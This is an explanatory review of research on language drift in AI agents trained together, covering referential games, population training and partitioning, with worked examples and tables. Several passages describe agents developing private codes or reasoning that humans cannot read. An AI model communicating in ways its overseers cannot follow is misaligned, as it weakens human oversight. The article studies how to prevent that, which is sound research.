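# Training dialogue agents against many partners to prevent private language

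## Why agents trained in pairs invent private codes, and why more partners might help

A dialogue agent is a program that converses to get something done, such as answering questions about a picture or negotiating a deal. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. People are too slow and expensive for the amount of practice this requires, so a second program usually plays the other side of the conversation. When that partner stands in for a human user, it is called a user simulator.

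If both programs learn at once, each adapts to the other, and they can end up with a private code that works well between them but nobody else can follow. The shift from ordinary usage towards such a code is called language drift. An assistant that only its simulator understands is of little use to a customer, and people who want to check what two AI systems are doing together need to be able to read their messages. Since at least 2018, researchers have tried to prevent drift by giving the agent many partners instead of one. Developers can pick the partners at random, replace them over time or make them deliberately different, hoping that a code agreed with one partner will fail with the next.

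### The referential game

Much of the research uses a very small conversation called the referential game. In *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) traces it to work by David Lewis in 1969. A sender sees a target, such as a picture, and produces a message. A receiver reads the message and has to pick the target from several candidates. In some variants, the receiver reconstructs the target or can ask for more information before choosing.

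Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, ran the game with pairs of cartoon scenes. A correct pick earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The sender learned by a standard rule called REINFORCE, which minimises

loss = −r × Σ log p(word *i* | earlier words, pictures),

where *r* is the reward and the sum runs over the words of the message. With *r* = 1, lowering the loss means raising the probability of every word just sent; with *r* = −1 it means lowering it. The receiver, meanwhile, learned from the right answers to interpret whatever the sender was currently producing. After training, one such sender got its own receiver to the right picture 98% of the time on a set of hard, similar-looking pairs. Human listeners who read the same messages scored 50%, which is what a coin would score. This sender had started from nothing, with a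 hundred meaningless symbols, so it had no English to lose. It had simply never had a reason to acquire any.

Agents trained in pairs invent private codes because the reward depends on whether the receiver's choice matches the target, and words affect it only through that choice. If the sender and receiver both swap the same two words throughout, every choice and every reward stays the same. Human usage is therefore one of a great many ways to assign words to things that score equally well.

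Suppose a pair of agents must name a ball, a cup and a key using the words "ball", "cup" and "key", with a different word for each object. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the words, and the pair gets a perfect score with any of them as long as both agents use the same one.

| Code | Word for the ball | Word for the cup | Word for the key | Score with the co-trained receiver | Score with an English reader |
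|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | cup | key | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | ball | key | cup | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | cup | ball | key | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | key | cup | ball | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | cup | key | ball | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | key | ball | cup | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If two pairs are trained separately, each equally likely to settle on any of the six codes, and then swap receivers, their codes agree on all three words in one case out of six, on one word in three cases and on none in two. On average, the receivers make 6 correct choices out of 18, or one third, which is no better than guessing without the message. Both pairs scored 100% with their original partners. Testing agents with partners from another training run is called cross-play, and it reveals failures that tests with the original partners miss.

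Once a pair has settled on a code, it is also hard to change. If the sender in the fifth row switched to English on its own, the pair would get every object wrong until the receiver adapted, so each agent's habit discourages the other from changing. This makes the code a convention, meaning that it works because both agents expect it, though another code would have worked as well.

### Starting from English

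Teaching both agents English first helps less than one might expect. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained together two trained translators, one from French to English and one from English to German. The French-to-English agent's reward was the probability that its partner assigned to the correct German sentence, and nothing scored the English in between. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Brandizzi reprints one of the resulting messages, for a photograph of an old man in a black jacket: "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table".

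Most of that gain did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the English-producing agent and trained only its partner, the German score still reached 22.4. Letting the English drift raised the German score by about two more points and lowered the English score by fifteen. That is a bad result for anyone who wants to read the messages, but the reward was based only on the German.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove more generally that when a single language model is rewarded only for its final answer, its written reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. This is because the expected reward depends only on the probability of the right answer, summed over every possible piece of reasoning. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability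 distribution lies from another, between human text and the model's. Training on fixed examples of text, by contrast, puts a finite ceiling on the drift. A message between two agents, like the model's reasoning, comes between the input and the result and is not scored itself.

Sullivan and Koller also ran a test similar to the swap in the three-object game. They trained several copies of each of three small models on school mathematics, then had copies guess one another's answers from partial reasoning. For the Llama and Gemma models, reward-trained copies were worse at this than copies trained on worked examples, so separate runs had drifted in different directions. The result was reversed for Qwen, which could already solve much of the task before training. Rewarding the outcome therefore permits drift, but the amount depends on how much the model has to change to earn the reward.

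### Three kinds of drift

"Drift" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may leave another untouched. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. After training on reward alone, a sender that initially wrote competent captions described a camping scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. An ordinary language model can detect this drift because it assigns such strings a very low probability. The average log-probability of a message fell from about −9 for the original captions to −442.

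In semantic drift, sentences stay grammatical but their words come to refer to different things. In one experiment, a sender described a tent on the ground as "the tent is in the tree" because it had come to use "tree" to mean the ground. A captioning model can check for this drift by estimating how probable the sentence is given the picture.

In pragmatic drift, the message can be fluent and true, but the partner takes it to mean something that a person would not. In one test, the sender chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which picture it meant, yet the receiver trained with the sender picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something extra, perhaps a yellow hat or even darker pixels.

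They tested for this fault with a sender that could only choose among captions people had written, which rules out bad grammar and false descriptions. When only the choosing mechanism learned, human listeners did slightly better than the receiver, 92% against 88%. When both agents' image-processing networks learned as well, the receiver rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. The receiver's improvement accounts for more of this shift than the modest human loss. Still, no check on the text alone could have found the shift, because people had written all the captions.

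Those networks were small, and today's language models start with a far better command of English, but they may still form habits specific to one partner. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models together to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each model had private valuations and its own reward, and neither earned anything if they failed to agree. The larger models, with 9 billion parameters, reached agreement with each other in 97.4% of games, but each reached agreement with a copy of itself in only about 71%. Habits that suit only the training partner could explain this gap, though the figures alone don't establish that.

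But the same models agreed with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they had never trained with, in 98.4% and 92.7% of games. The best model trained against a fixed partner reached 86.4%, even though DeepSeek had been that partner. Any convention the pair had developed therefore did not prevent them from agreeing with an outside model. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter pair showed no advantage from training together, since its members agreed with each other less often (51.7%) than with their own copies (about 64%). The evidence for co-adaptation in these models is mixed, and a convention formed by two partners need not be a private code.

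### The community hypothesis

If pairs invent private codes because each agent has only one partner to satisfy, giving it more partners might help. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) compared paired agents to twins, who sometimes develop a private language. They argued that most people don't because they have to talk to a whole community. A separate language for each acquaintance would be extremely inefficient, so people keep to the common one even where a private shorthand would be quicker. The researchers expected the same pressure to work on artificial agents and tested the idea in a visual question-and-answer game.

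Arithmetic supports the hypothesis up to a point. A group of eight has 28 pairs, and a member with a separate code for each partner would have to remember seven codes and know which partner it was addressing each time. In the example of the ball, the cup and the key, suppose one sender is paired at random with two receivers, one using the first code in the table and the other the fifth. These codes use different words for every object. If the sender cannot tell the receivers apart, each message is right for at most one of them, so the sender's average score cannot exceed 50%. If all three agents adopt the same code, the score returns to 100%. The hypothesis relies on this pressure, which favours a common code over several separate ones, but any of the six codes in the table would work equally well as the common one.

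The best evidence that the number of partners changes a language comes from an experiment on people. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, divided 144 Dutch-speaking adults into 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. Over about five hours, each group built a language from scratch by typing nonsense words from a restricted set of letters. One participant typed a description of an unfamiliar shape moving in some direction, and the other had to pick out that scene from eight. Partners changed every round. Everyone played the same number of rounds, so each pair met at least four times in the small groups but only twice in the large ones. The number of scenes grew from 8 to 23, which made it harder to rely on memorised labels.

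The main measure was structure, the degree to which similar scenes received similar descriptions. For each participant, Raviv and colleagues correlated the differences between scenes (in shape and angle) with the differences between the typed labels. *Community size matters when people create a new language* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2019) gives an example of structure. In one group, "wowo-ik" meant a certain shape moving up and to the right, "wowo-ii" meant the same shape moving straight up, and "mop-ik" meant a different shape moving up and to the right. Someone who knows what the parts mean can work out a label they have never seen.

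Languages in the groups of eight became structured faster and ended up more structured, by 0.11 on the correlation scale (p = 0.006). Some groups of four never got beyond a list of unrelated labels. Groups of both sizes ended up similar in accuracy and in how far members used the same labels, although members of the large groups had more than twice as many people to agree with and about half as much practice with each. Variety seems to have driven the gains in structure, which were larger after rounds in which a group had more competing labels for the same scene. Once the analysis accounted for this, how often pairs had already met no longer had a significant effect.

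This supports part of the community hypothesis, because having more partners pushed people away from arbitrary labels and towards a system without a loss of understanding. However, Agarwal and colleagues hoped to preserve a language that agents already had, whereas these participants were inventing one and were forbidden to use Dutch. The 24 languages also all differed from each other. A regular grammar would presumably make another group's language easier to learn, but a newcomer would still have to learn what words like "wowo" meant.

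### Understanding within the group and understanding by people

Whether the agents in a population understand one another is a separate question from whether people understand them. A high score among the agents shows only that they understand one another. They would score just as well if they had all adopted a shared dialect that no outsider could read.

Current language models show the same separation without any joint training. They can form conventions with each other but have trouble forming them with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs described pictures to each other over repeated rounds. Human pairs began at 81% accuracy and reached 93% by the fifth round. Pairs of AI systems started lower but quickly caught up. When a person worked with GPT-5, accuracy began at 54% and improved only about as fast as in human pairs, so these mixed pairs stayed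 behind.

Fay and Ellison (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, come closest to testing how group size affects outsiders' ability to learn a code. They used drawings from a game like Pictionary, in which some people had always played with the same partner and others had changed partners within a group of eight. The drawings became simpler with practice. One pair first drew "theatre" as a stage with curtains, actors and an audience, but later drew it as a line and two circles. A group of eight reduced "museum" to a dinosaur bone. Fay and Ellison then asked 78 students who had not played the game to learn what the drawings meant, and counted how many attempts each student needed to identify each drawing three times in a row.

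Outsiders needed about 3.6 attempts for early drawings by pairs and 3.5 for those by groups of eight. For late drawings, they needed 4.3 and 3.9. The groups' late drawings were easier than the pairs', probably because a sign has to keep some resemblance to its subject to stay in use across a succession of new partners. Having more partners slowed the loss of legibility but did not prevent it, since outsiders still found the groups' late drawings harder than the early ones. The early drawings resemble a pre-trained agent's English in that strangers can understand them before any private history has built up.

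## Random pairing in a visual question-and-answer game

Agarwal and colleagues tested the community hypothesis on agents that could already produce English. They gave one agent three partners, drew one of the three at random for each batch of training images, and compared the result with an ordinary pair. Only the pair's language deteriorated severely. The difference from the larger groups was large, but the design allows more than one explanation.

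### The image-guessing game

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent, the questioner, has to work out what is in a photograph that only the other agent, the answerer, can see. Both start with a one-sentence caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo", and then exchange ten questions and answers. Unlike the receiver in a simple referential game, the questioner also speaks and decides what to ask about.

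After each answer, the questioner guesses the photograph by predicting a list of 4,096 numbers, which is how a standard image-recognition network summarises a picture. The error is the squared distance between the predicted list and the true one. Both agents receive the same reward:

reward for a round = error before the round − error after the round.

If the error starts at 10, falls to 7 after the first answer and rises to 8 after the second, the rewards are 3 and −1, which add up to the overall improvement of 2. Both agents therefore get a negative reward for an exchange that misleads the questioner. They learn from these rewards by REINFORCE, as Lazaridou and colleagues' sender did, and again nothing in the reward refers to English.

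Das and colleagues made the agents use words partly so that people could read the conversations and partly to prevent cheating. An answerer that could send numbers would send the summary of the picture and ignore the question. Similarly, in a toy world of 64 images, an answerer with at least 64 symbols used one symbol per image, whatever the questioner asked. For real photographs, Das and colleagues first trained both agents to imitate human conversations so that they would start out using English.

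That seems to have been enough in their case. After ten rounds, the reward-trained agents ranked the true photograph more than 3 percentile points higher than agents trained only to imitate. People could still follow the conversations. When readers used the transcripts to pick the photograph out of 16, they gave it an average rank of 2.73 with the reward-trained agents' transcripts and 3.70 with the imitators'. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless say this earlier work suffered from incoherent dialogue, and when they built their own version of the pair, its language deteriorated badly.

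### Three partners, drawn at random

Agarwal and colleagues first trained the agents to imitate people. Their data covered about 82,000 training photographs, each with ten questions and answers that two people had typed to each other. Over 15 passes through the data, the questioner learned to predict the human's next question and the answerer learned to predict the human's next answer. The agents did not talk to each other in this phase, so neither had to cope with the other's mistakes.

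Training then moved gradually from imitation to reward, following Das and colleagues. For the first *K* rounds of each conversation the agents kept imitating the human text, and for the remaining 10 − *K* rounds they talked to each other and learned from the reward. *K* started at 9 and fell to 0 over ten passes. This is meant to stop one bad question early in training from disrupting everything after it.

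At the start of this second phase, Agarwal and colleagues created a population by making three copies of the trained answerer, all with the same weights, and keeping a single questioner. For each batch of photographs, the program drew one of the three answerers at random. That answerer and the questioner held a ten-round conversation about each photograph, and only those two updated their weights. The questioner received no label for its partner, so it could not use a label to choose a separate code for each one. A second version used three questioners and one answerer.

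(Anyone re-implementing this should note that the published pseudocode subtracts the errors in the wrong order, which would reward bad guesses. The equation in the text has the order given above, so this is presumably a misprint.)

They never used several agents on both sides at once. *Mind Your Language*, an earlier workshop version by Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), left that for future work and mentioned the risk that the updates would become too unstable. The experiment therefore covers one agent with several partners, each of which still trained with only that agent.

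### How well the answers matched human ones

One test measured how closely the answerer still resembled a person. The answerer received a human conversation, a new human question and 100 candidate answers, including the one the person had given, and ranked the candidates by the probability it assigned to each. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the human answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions. Recall at 10 is the share of questions for which the human answer is in the top ten, and recall at 1 is the share for which it comes first. Only the workshop version reports recall at 1.

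| Training | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.610 | 34.7% | 72.7% |
| Reward, one pair | 0.459 | 16.0% | 72.3% |
| Reward, one questioner and three answerers | 0.601 | 34.8% | 72.5% |
| Reward, three questioners and one answerer | 0.590 | 33.6% | 72.6% |

After reward training, the paired answerer ranked the human answer first less than half as often as before, but kept it in the top ten almost as often. The training seems to have moved the human answer down a few places without making it improbable. With three partners on either side, nearly all of the loss disappeared. But no reward-trained system beat plain imitation on mean reciprocal rank, so on this measure the extra partners only reversed losses that reward training had caused.

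The values in the table cannot all be right. The workshop version also reports that the imitation-only agent put the human answer in the top five 57.7% of the time, which limits how high its mean reciprocal rank could be. The 34.7% of answers in first place contribute 1 each, the 22.9% in places two to five at most 1/2, the 15.0% in places six to ten at most 1/6, and the rest at most 1/11. The mean is therefore at most about 0.51, well below the reported 0.610. The same calculation gives at most 0.41 for the single pair, against a reported 0.459, and the other two systems also exceed their limits. Later versions leave out recall at 1 and at 5, so the conflict is not visible there. Both measures agree on the direction and show a large gap, so the comparison between systems is more believable than any single figure.

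### What human raters thought

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 61 people to compare conversations about 102 photographs. For each photograph, a rater saw a transcript from each of the four systems and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Some raters saw only the caption and judged the questions, while others saw the photograph as well and judged the answers. Both groups judged overall coherence. These are the average ranks:

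| What people judged | Imitation only | One pair | Three answerers | Three questioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Coherence (raters of questions) | 2.08 | 3.73 | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Coherence (raters of answers) | 2.09 | 3.64 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

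The single pair came last by a wide margin on every measure (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The kind of exchange that Agarwal and colleagues wanted to prevent shows why. The question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" received the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his". The system with three questioners did slightly better than the one with three answerers on the relevance of answers and on coherence. Otherwise the tests found no significant difference between the three-partner systems and imitation. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a community can eliminate the loss of intelligibility that reward training causes.

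Rankings are weak evidence for that conclusion, though. If one system is nearly always last, the other three share ranks one to three and average about 2, whether they are all excellent or all mediocre. The 49 rankings for questions and 53 for answers add up to exactly 102, so it seems that one person ranked each photograph's transcripts, which would leave no way to check whether raters agreed.

The workshop version used a smaller sample of 20 students and four photographs, which gave a misleading result about questions. Agarwal and colleagues took the results to prove that having several answerers improves the questions and having several questioners improves the answers. The advantage for answers held up in the larger study, but the relevance of questions was practically the same in both arrangements (2.20 and 2.24).

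### How much the conversation mattered

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether avoiding a private code made the agents worse at the game. They ranked all 40,000 test photographs by their distance from the questioner's guess and recorded the percentile of the correct one. The imitation-only agents got worse as the conversation went on, probably because they had never seen each other's questions and answers in training. Performance stayed steady for all the reward-trained systems, including those with three partners.

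However, any gain or loss was very small. The graph in the workshop version runs only from the 86.5th to the 88.25th percentile, so the largest difference it could show is 1.75 percentile points, or 700 places out of 40,000.

The caption is probably the reason. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt Das and colleagues' imitation-trained agents and replaced parts of the input with random words. With the input intact, the questioner placed the true photograph at the 92.6th percentile after ten rounds. Scrambling every word of the answers lowered this by 0.8 points, and scrambling the questions lowered it by 3.0. Scrambling the content of the caption lowered it by 40.1, to barely above chance. Replacing the answerer's photograph with noise changed it by only 0.4. Mironenco and colleagues did not test reward-trained agents, which may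 make more use of the conversation. But when Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) designed a similar game in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, they dropped the caption because it left so little for the dialogue to add.

This weakens the claim that the three-partner agents communicated as well as the pair did, because a questioner can score well here while learning almost nothing from the answers. It also makes it less certain that the pair developed a private code, which would have to carry information between them. If the words hardly affect the guess, the reward gives the agents little guidance on which words to use, and their English could decay without acquiring any new meaning. A difference of at most 1.75 points is weak evidence for Agarwal and colleagues' description of drifting agents as understanding each other much better. One way to test for a private code would be to scramble the pair's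 messages, which should make the guesses worse if the nonsense carried information.

### Shared beginnings and unequal training

All three copies started from the same human-trained weights, so they shared English from the first batch. They could keep using English without coordinating, but switching to another code would have required several agents to change together. The experiment therefore tests whether extra partners slow the drift away from a human language. It provides no evidence that a group starting without a human language would develop one.

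The raters also only read transcripts. A conversation can seem normal to a reader even when the partners attach special meanings to what they say, as Lazaridou and colleagues' agents did with the man in the hat. Playing with the agent is a harder test. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people question Das and colleagues' answerer. The players needed 7.19 guesses after the answerer's reward training and 6.86 before, a difference well within the margin of error.

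Answerers with several partners may also drift less because each gets less reward training, an explanation Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss. All the reward-trained systems had the same total amount of training, and each of three answerers takes part in only about a third of the batches. If *K* falls by one with each pass, every photograph produces 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges that the agents learn from by reward. A paired answerer learns from all 55, while each of three answerers learns from about 18. Agarwal and colleagues found that language gets worse the longer two agents learn from each other, so an answerer with a third of the reward training should drift less even if the variety of partners has no effect.

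Less training of the agent under test cannot account for the whole benefit, because an agent alone on its side gets every update and still benefits. The lone answerer with three questioners learned from all 55 exchanges per photograph, just like the paired one, and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.590 against the pair's 0.459. Raters gave its answers an average relevance rank of 1.84, against 3.77 for the pair's. The lone questioner also kept its language, with an average relevance rank of 2.20 against 3.57.

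The partners' fewer updates could still matter indirectly. Each of the lone agent's partners had changed about a third as much as a paired partner would have, so each was probably closer to its original English. The lone agent may have kept its language because its partners changed slowly, and one slow partner might have worked as well as three. One control would be a single pair in which one agent updates on only a third of the batches. If the other agent kept its language, the number of partners would not be the reason. A second control would train the group three times as long, so that every copy received as many updates as a paired agent. Without these runs, the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of slower change.

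Some evidence suggests that a slow partner isn't enough by itself. Cogswell and colleagues trained a questioner with a fixed answerer. They measured the perplexity of the questions, which is high when a language model trained on human questions assigns them low probability. In the simplest version of the game, a questioner that had only imitated people scored 2.6. A conventionally built questioner that then learned from its guessing success scored 10.6, and 40.7 in a harder version with nine photographs and nine rounds. Its questions had become hard to understand even though the answerer never changed. The two questioners also differed somewhat in design, and the game had no caption, so this does not settle what happened in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. It does suggest that drift can come from one agent exploiting a fixed partner's quirks, and training with several partners that have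 different quirks might reduce it.

However, three copies of one agent may not have very different quirks. The partners in Agarwal and colleagues' study could differ only because of the batches each happened to receive and the words it sampled, so if variety protected the language, a small amount was enough.

### The published version and later re-runs

The 2019 version by Agarwal and colleagues has the same scores and rankings. Its main addition is an argument that the extra partners act as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training conditions too closely. The researchers add up the loss over all the answerers and treat everything except the first answerer's share as regularisation. But the algorithm draws one partner per batch, so no single update contains that sum. More importantly, the remainder comes from the same guessing task played with other partners. It may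 discourage habits that suit only one partner, but nothing in it refers to English.

The size of the benefit also depends on how badly the single pair does, and single pairs did much better in other studies. Das and colleagues found small improvements on the answer-ranking test after reward training, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found a steep fall. Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues retrained the pair on a newer release of the same data in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (2019). The mean reciprocal rank was 0.462 after imitation and 0.464 after reward training, and the human answer ranked first about 36% of the time in both cases.

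Murahari and colleagues supervised the first four rounds of each conversation throughout training, whereas Agarwal and colleagues gradually reduced the number of supervised rounds to zero. The continued supervision may have protected the language, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Das and colleagues also reduced the number to zero. The agents also had different architectures. Murahari and colleagues built on an existing implementation of Das and colleagues' method, so their result is not fully independent of the original.

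Murahari and colleagues did find that their re-trained pair repeated itself. It asked only 6.7 different questions in ten rounds, so some exchanges added nothing. They kept the single pair and changed the questioner's objective, rewarding it for moving to a different internal state after each exchange. The number of different questions rose to 8.2, and human judges found the conversations more fluent, consistent and detailed than those of the ordinary pair. The answerer's score on the ranking test stayed about the same, at 0.465.

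Agents that start with human language have drifted from it in other settings, as Lee and colleagues showed with their translators. In this game, the drift was severe in one implementation and hardly noticeable in two others. The results of Das and colleagues and of Murahari and colleagues cast doubt on how much drift there usually is to repair. Neither group trained an agent with several partners, so it remains open whether three partners would repair drift elsewhere.

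## What agents learn when partners are mixed

Random pairing discourages a private code only if the next partner can't learn it too. That was true in the earlier example of the ball, the cup and the key, where the receivers never changed and the agents had only three words. In actual training, receivers keep learning and agents usually have more words than they need. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, showed that one receiver can then learn several private codes at once, which removes the senders' main incentive to agree on a shared code. They also tested a change to the training procedure that restores that incentive.

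### A receiver with several senders

Michel and colleagues used the referential game, with equal numbers of senders and receivers. The program repeatedly picked one sender and one receiver to play and learn. The receiver gave each candidate object a probability and learned to raise the probability of the true object. The sender's reward was the logarithm of that probability.

Suppose a receiver hears equally often from *n* senders. Write πᵢ(m | x) for the probability that sender *i* produces message *m* when it sees object *x*, and p(x) for how often that object comes up. The receiver doesn't know who is speaking, so the messages might as well come from a single sender that picks one of the *n* codes at random each time. This imaginary sender is the mixture:

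π̄(m | x) = (1/n) × [π₁(m | x) + … + πₙ(m | x)].

For each message, the receiver has a total probability of 1 to divide among the objects. Its average log-probability is highest when the division matches how often each object really lies behind that message. Bayes' rule gives those frequencies:

ρ*(x | m) = π̄(m | x) p(x) / Σ π̄(m | y) p(y), with the sum running over all objects *y*.

This is the posterior of the mixture, and a receiver with enough capacity and enough training arrives at it. If every receiver hears every sender, they all arrive at the same one, so it no longer matters which receiver a sender meets. Adding up the senders' rewards gives the objective of the whole population:

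average of log ρ*(x | m), with *x* drawn from p(x) and *m* from π̄(m | x).

A single pair has this same objective, with one sender's code in place of the mixture. Fifty pairs therefore have the same objective as one pair whose sender uses a mixture of fifty codes. No term in the formula compares one sender's code with another's. Michel and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies often found little benefit from larger populations. In their own fully connected groups, languages were about as well structured with 3 pairs as with 20.

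### Spare words and collisions

Suppose sender A uses word 1 for a cat and word 2 for a dog, while sender B uses words 3 and 4. Cats and dogs are equally common, and the receiver hears each sender half the time. Word 1 only ever comes from A looking at a cat, so

ρ*(cat | 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The same goes for the other three words. The receiver understands both senders perfectly, although the two senders share no words, and neither sender would gain by changing.

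If B instead reverses A's words, using 2 for a cat and 1 for a dog, word 1 means a cat half the time and a dog half the time, so ρ*(cat | 1) = ½ and the receiver's accuracy falls to 50%. The pressure to agree comes from collisions like this one, in which two senders use the same message for different objects.

Michel and colleagues' agents had far more messages available than they needed to avoid collisions. A message could contain up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 20¹⁰, or 10¹³, messages. One of their two data sets had 10⁴ synthetic objects, each a combination of four attributes with ten possible values. A code needs one message per object, so the channel could hold about a billion codes without overlap. Twenty senders with separate codes would use 200,000 messages, or one in every 50 million available. If they chose these at random, the expected number of collisions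 in the whole population would be about 0.002. Neural networks don't choose at random and probably collide more often.

Learning an extra vocabulary is also much easier for a network than for a person. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied a population where each agent could only speak or only listen. As predicted, the listeners learned each speaker's code, so success reached about 95% without a common language.

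Agents paired at random can develop separate codes, but they do not always do so. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) found that senders trained as a population came to use very similar messages for the same image, whereas senders from separately trained pairs did not. The researchers observed receivers learning a union of different codes only informally, and only when messages consisted of discrete symbols.

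Agents that start from English have overlapping vocabularies, which should help prevent private language. If one sender starts using "tree" to mean the ground, it conflicts with every other sender that still uses the word normally. However, a sender can drift into strings nobody else produces without causing any such conflict. Conflicts between senders are therefore unlikely to explain everything in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where having three partners also protected the agents' grammar.

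### Partitioned training

Michel and colleagues' remedy, which they call partitioning, is to stop receivers from learning other senders' codes. They pair each sender with one receiver as two halves of one agent. Receiver *i* learns only from sender *i*'s messages, while sender *i* still plays with all neighbouring receivers and learns from the rewards. A sender with an unusual code can therefore no longer rely on other receivers to adapt to it.

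Receiver *j* now arrives at the posterior of its own sender's code, πⱼ(x | m), and not that of the mixture. Let U(i, j) be the average reward when sender *i* speaks to receiver *j*, and let *nᵢ* be the number of receivers that sender *i* plays with, including its own. The sender's objective then has two parts:

objective of sender *i* = (1/nᵢ) × [U(i, i) + Σ U(i, j)], with the sum running over the other receivers *j*.

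Michel and colleagues call U(i, i) internal communication and the sum mutual intelligibility. Because the reward is a log-probability, a line of algebra brings out what the sum does:

U(i, j) = U(i, i) − average of KL(πᵢ(x | m) ‖ πⱼ(x | m)) over the messages that sender *i* produces.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a message means in sender *i*'s code and what receiver *j* takes it to mean. It is zero only if the two agree, so the objective now directly penalises differences between codes, even where no words collide.

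The table illustrates the change with the cat-and-dog example. It gives the average accuracy over all four pairings of two senders and two receivers, assuming that receivers guess the meaning of unfamiliar words. Sender A always uses 1 for a cat and 2 for a dog.

| B's word for a cat | B's word for a dog | Receivers learn from both senders | Each receiver learns only from its own sender |
|---|---|---|---|
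| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary random pairing makes no distinction between a common vocabulary and two separate ones. With partitioning, separate vocabularies cost a quarter of the score.

A simple version of this procedure would be slow, because a receiver in a large group would rarely be paired with its own sender. Michel and colleagues therefore have two receivers read every message. The partner's receiver determines the sender's reward, and the sender's own receiver learns from the message. Only one of the two receivers has to update, so training takes just 5% longer.

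### Twenty pairs in a ring

Michel and colleagues arranged 20 sender–receiver pairs in a ring to test whether agents could understand strangers. Each sender played with its own receiver and those of its two neighbours. The other 17 receivers were strangers, connected to it only through a chain of neighbours. The researchers ran the experiment three times on the synthetic objects and three times on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They also measured how similar two senders' messages for the same object were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

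| Measure | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, partitioned | Synthetic objects, ordinary | Synthetic objects, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy with new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Message similarity, training partners | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Message similarity, new partners | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

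With ordinary training, a receiver's accuracy was almost perfect for its own sender and both neighbours, but nearly zero for senders two places away. The agents had learned a few local codes rather than a general language. With partitioning, accuracy on the photographs declined gradually with distance, to about 95% for agents on opposite sides of the ring.

Under ordinary training, accuracy improved between all pairs of agents for about ten passes through the photographs, even between agents that had not trained together. After that, it continued to improve between training partners but fell between the others. In the partitioned population, partners first reached about 99% accuracy, and accuracy between distant pairs then rose quickly to more than 90%.

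The synthetic objects gave a weaker result. Partitioning raised accuracy with new partners from 7.8% to 40.4%, but the standard deviation across pairs was 29 points, so many new pairs still communicated badly. The messages also remained quite different even where accuracy was high, with a similarity of only 0.37. This fits the formula above, since a sender only needs to use messages that the other receiver interprets correctly, even if the other sender would choose different ones.

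The size of the problem also depends on the shape of the network. Michel and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with more neighbours per agent:

| Neighbours per agent | New partners, ordinary | New partners, partitioned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 99.9% |

With six neighbours, random pairing did almost as well as partitioning. The derivation doesn't predict this because it describes perfect receivers at the end of training, which do as well with seven codes as with one. Real receivers have to learn the codes, and seven similar codes are presumably easier to learn than seven unrelated ones. In theory, then, private codes can survive random pairing, and in the sparse ring they did, but this doesn't mean they usually will when each agent has many partners.

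### How much co-adaptation is too much

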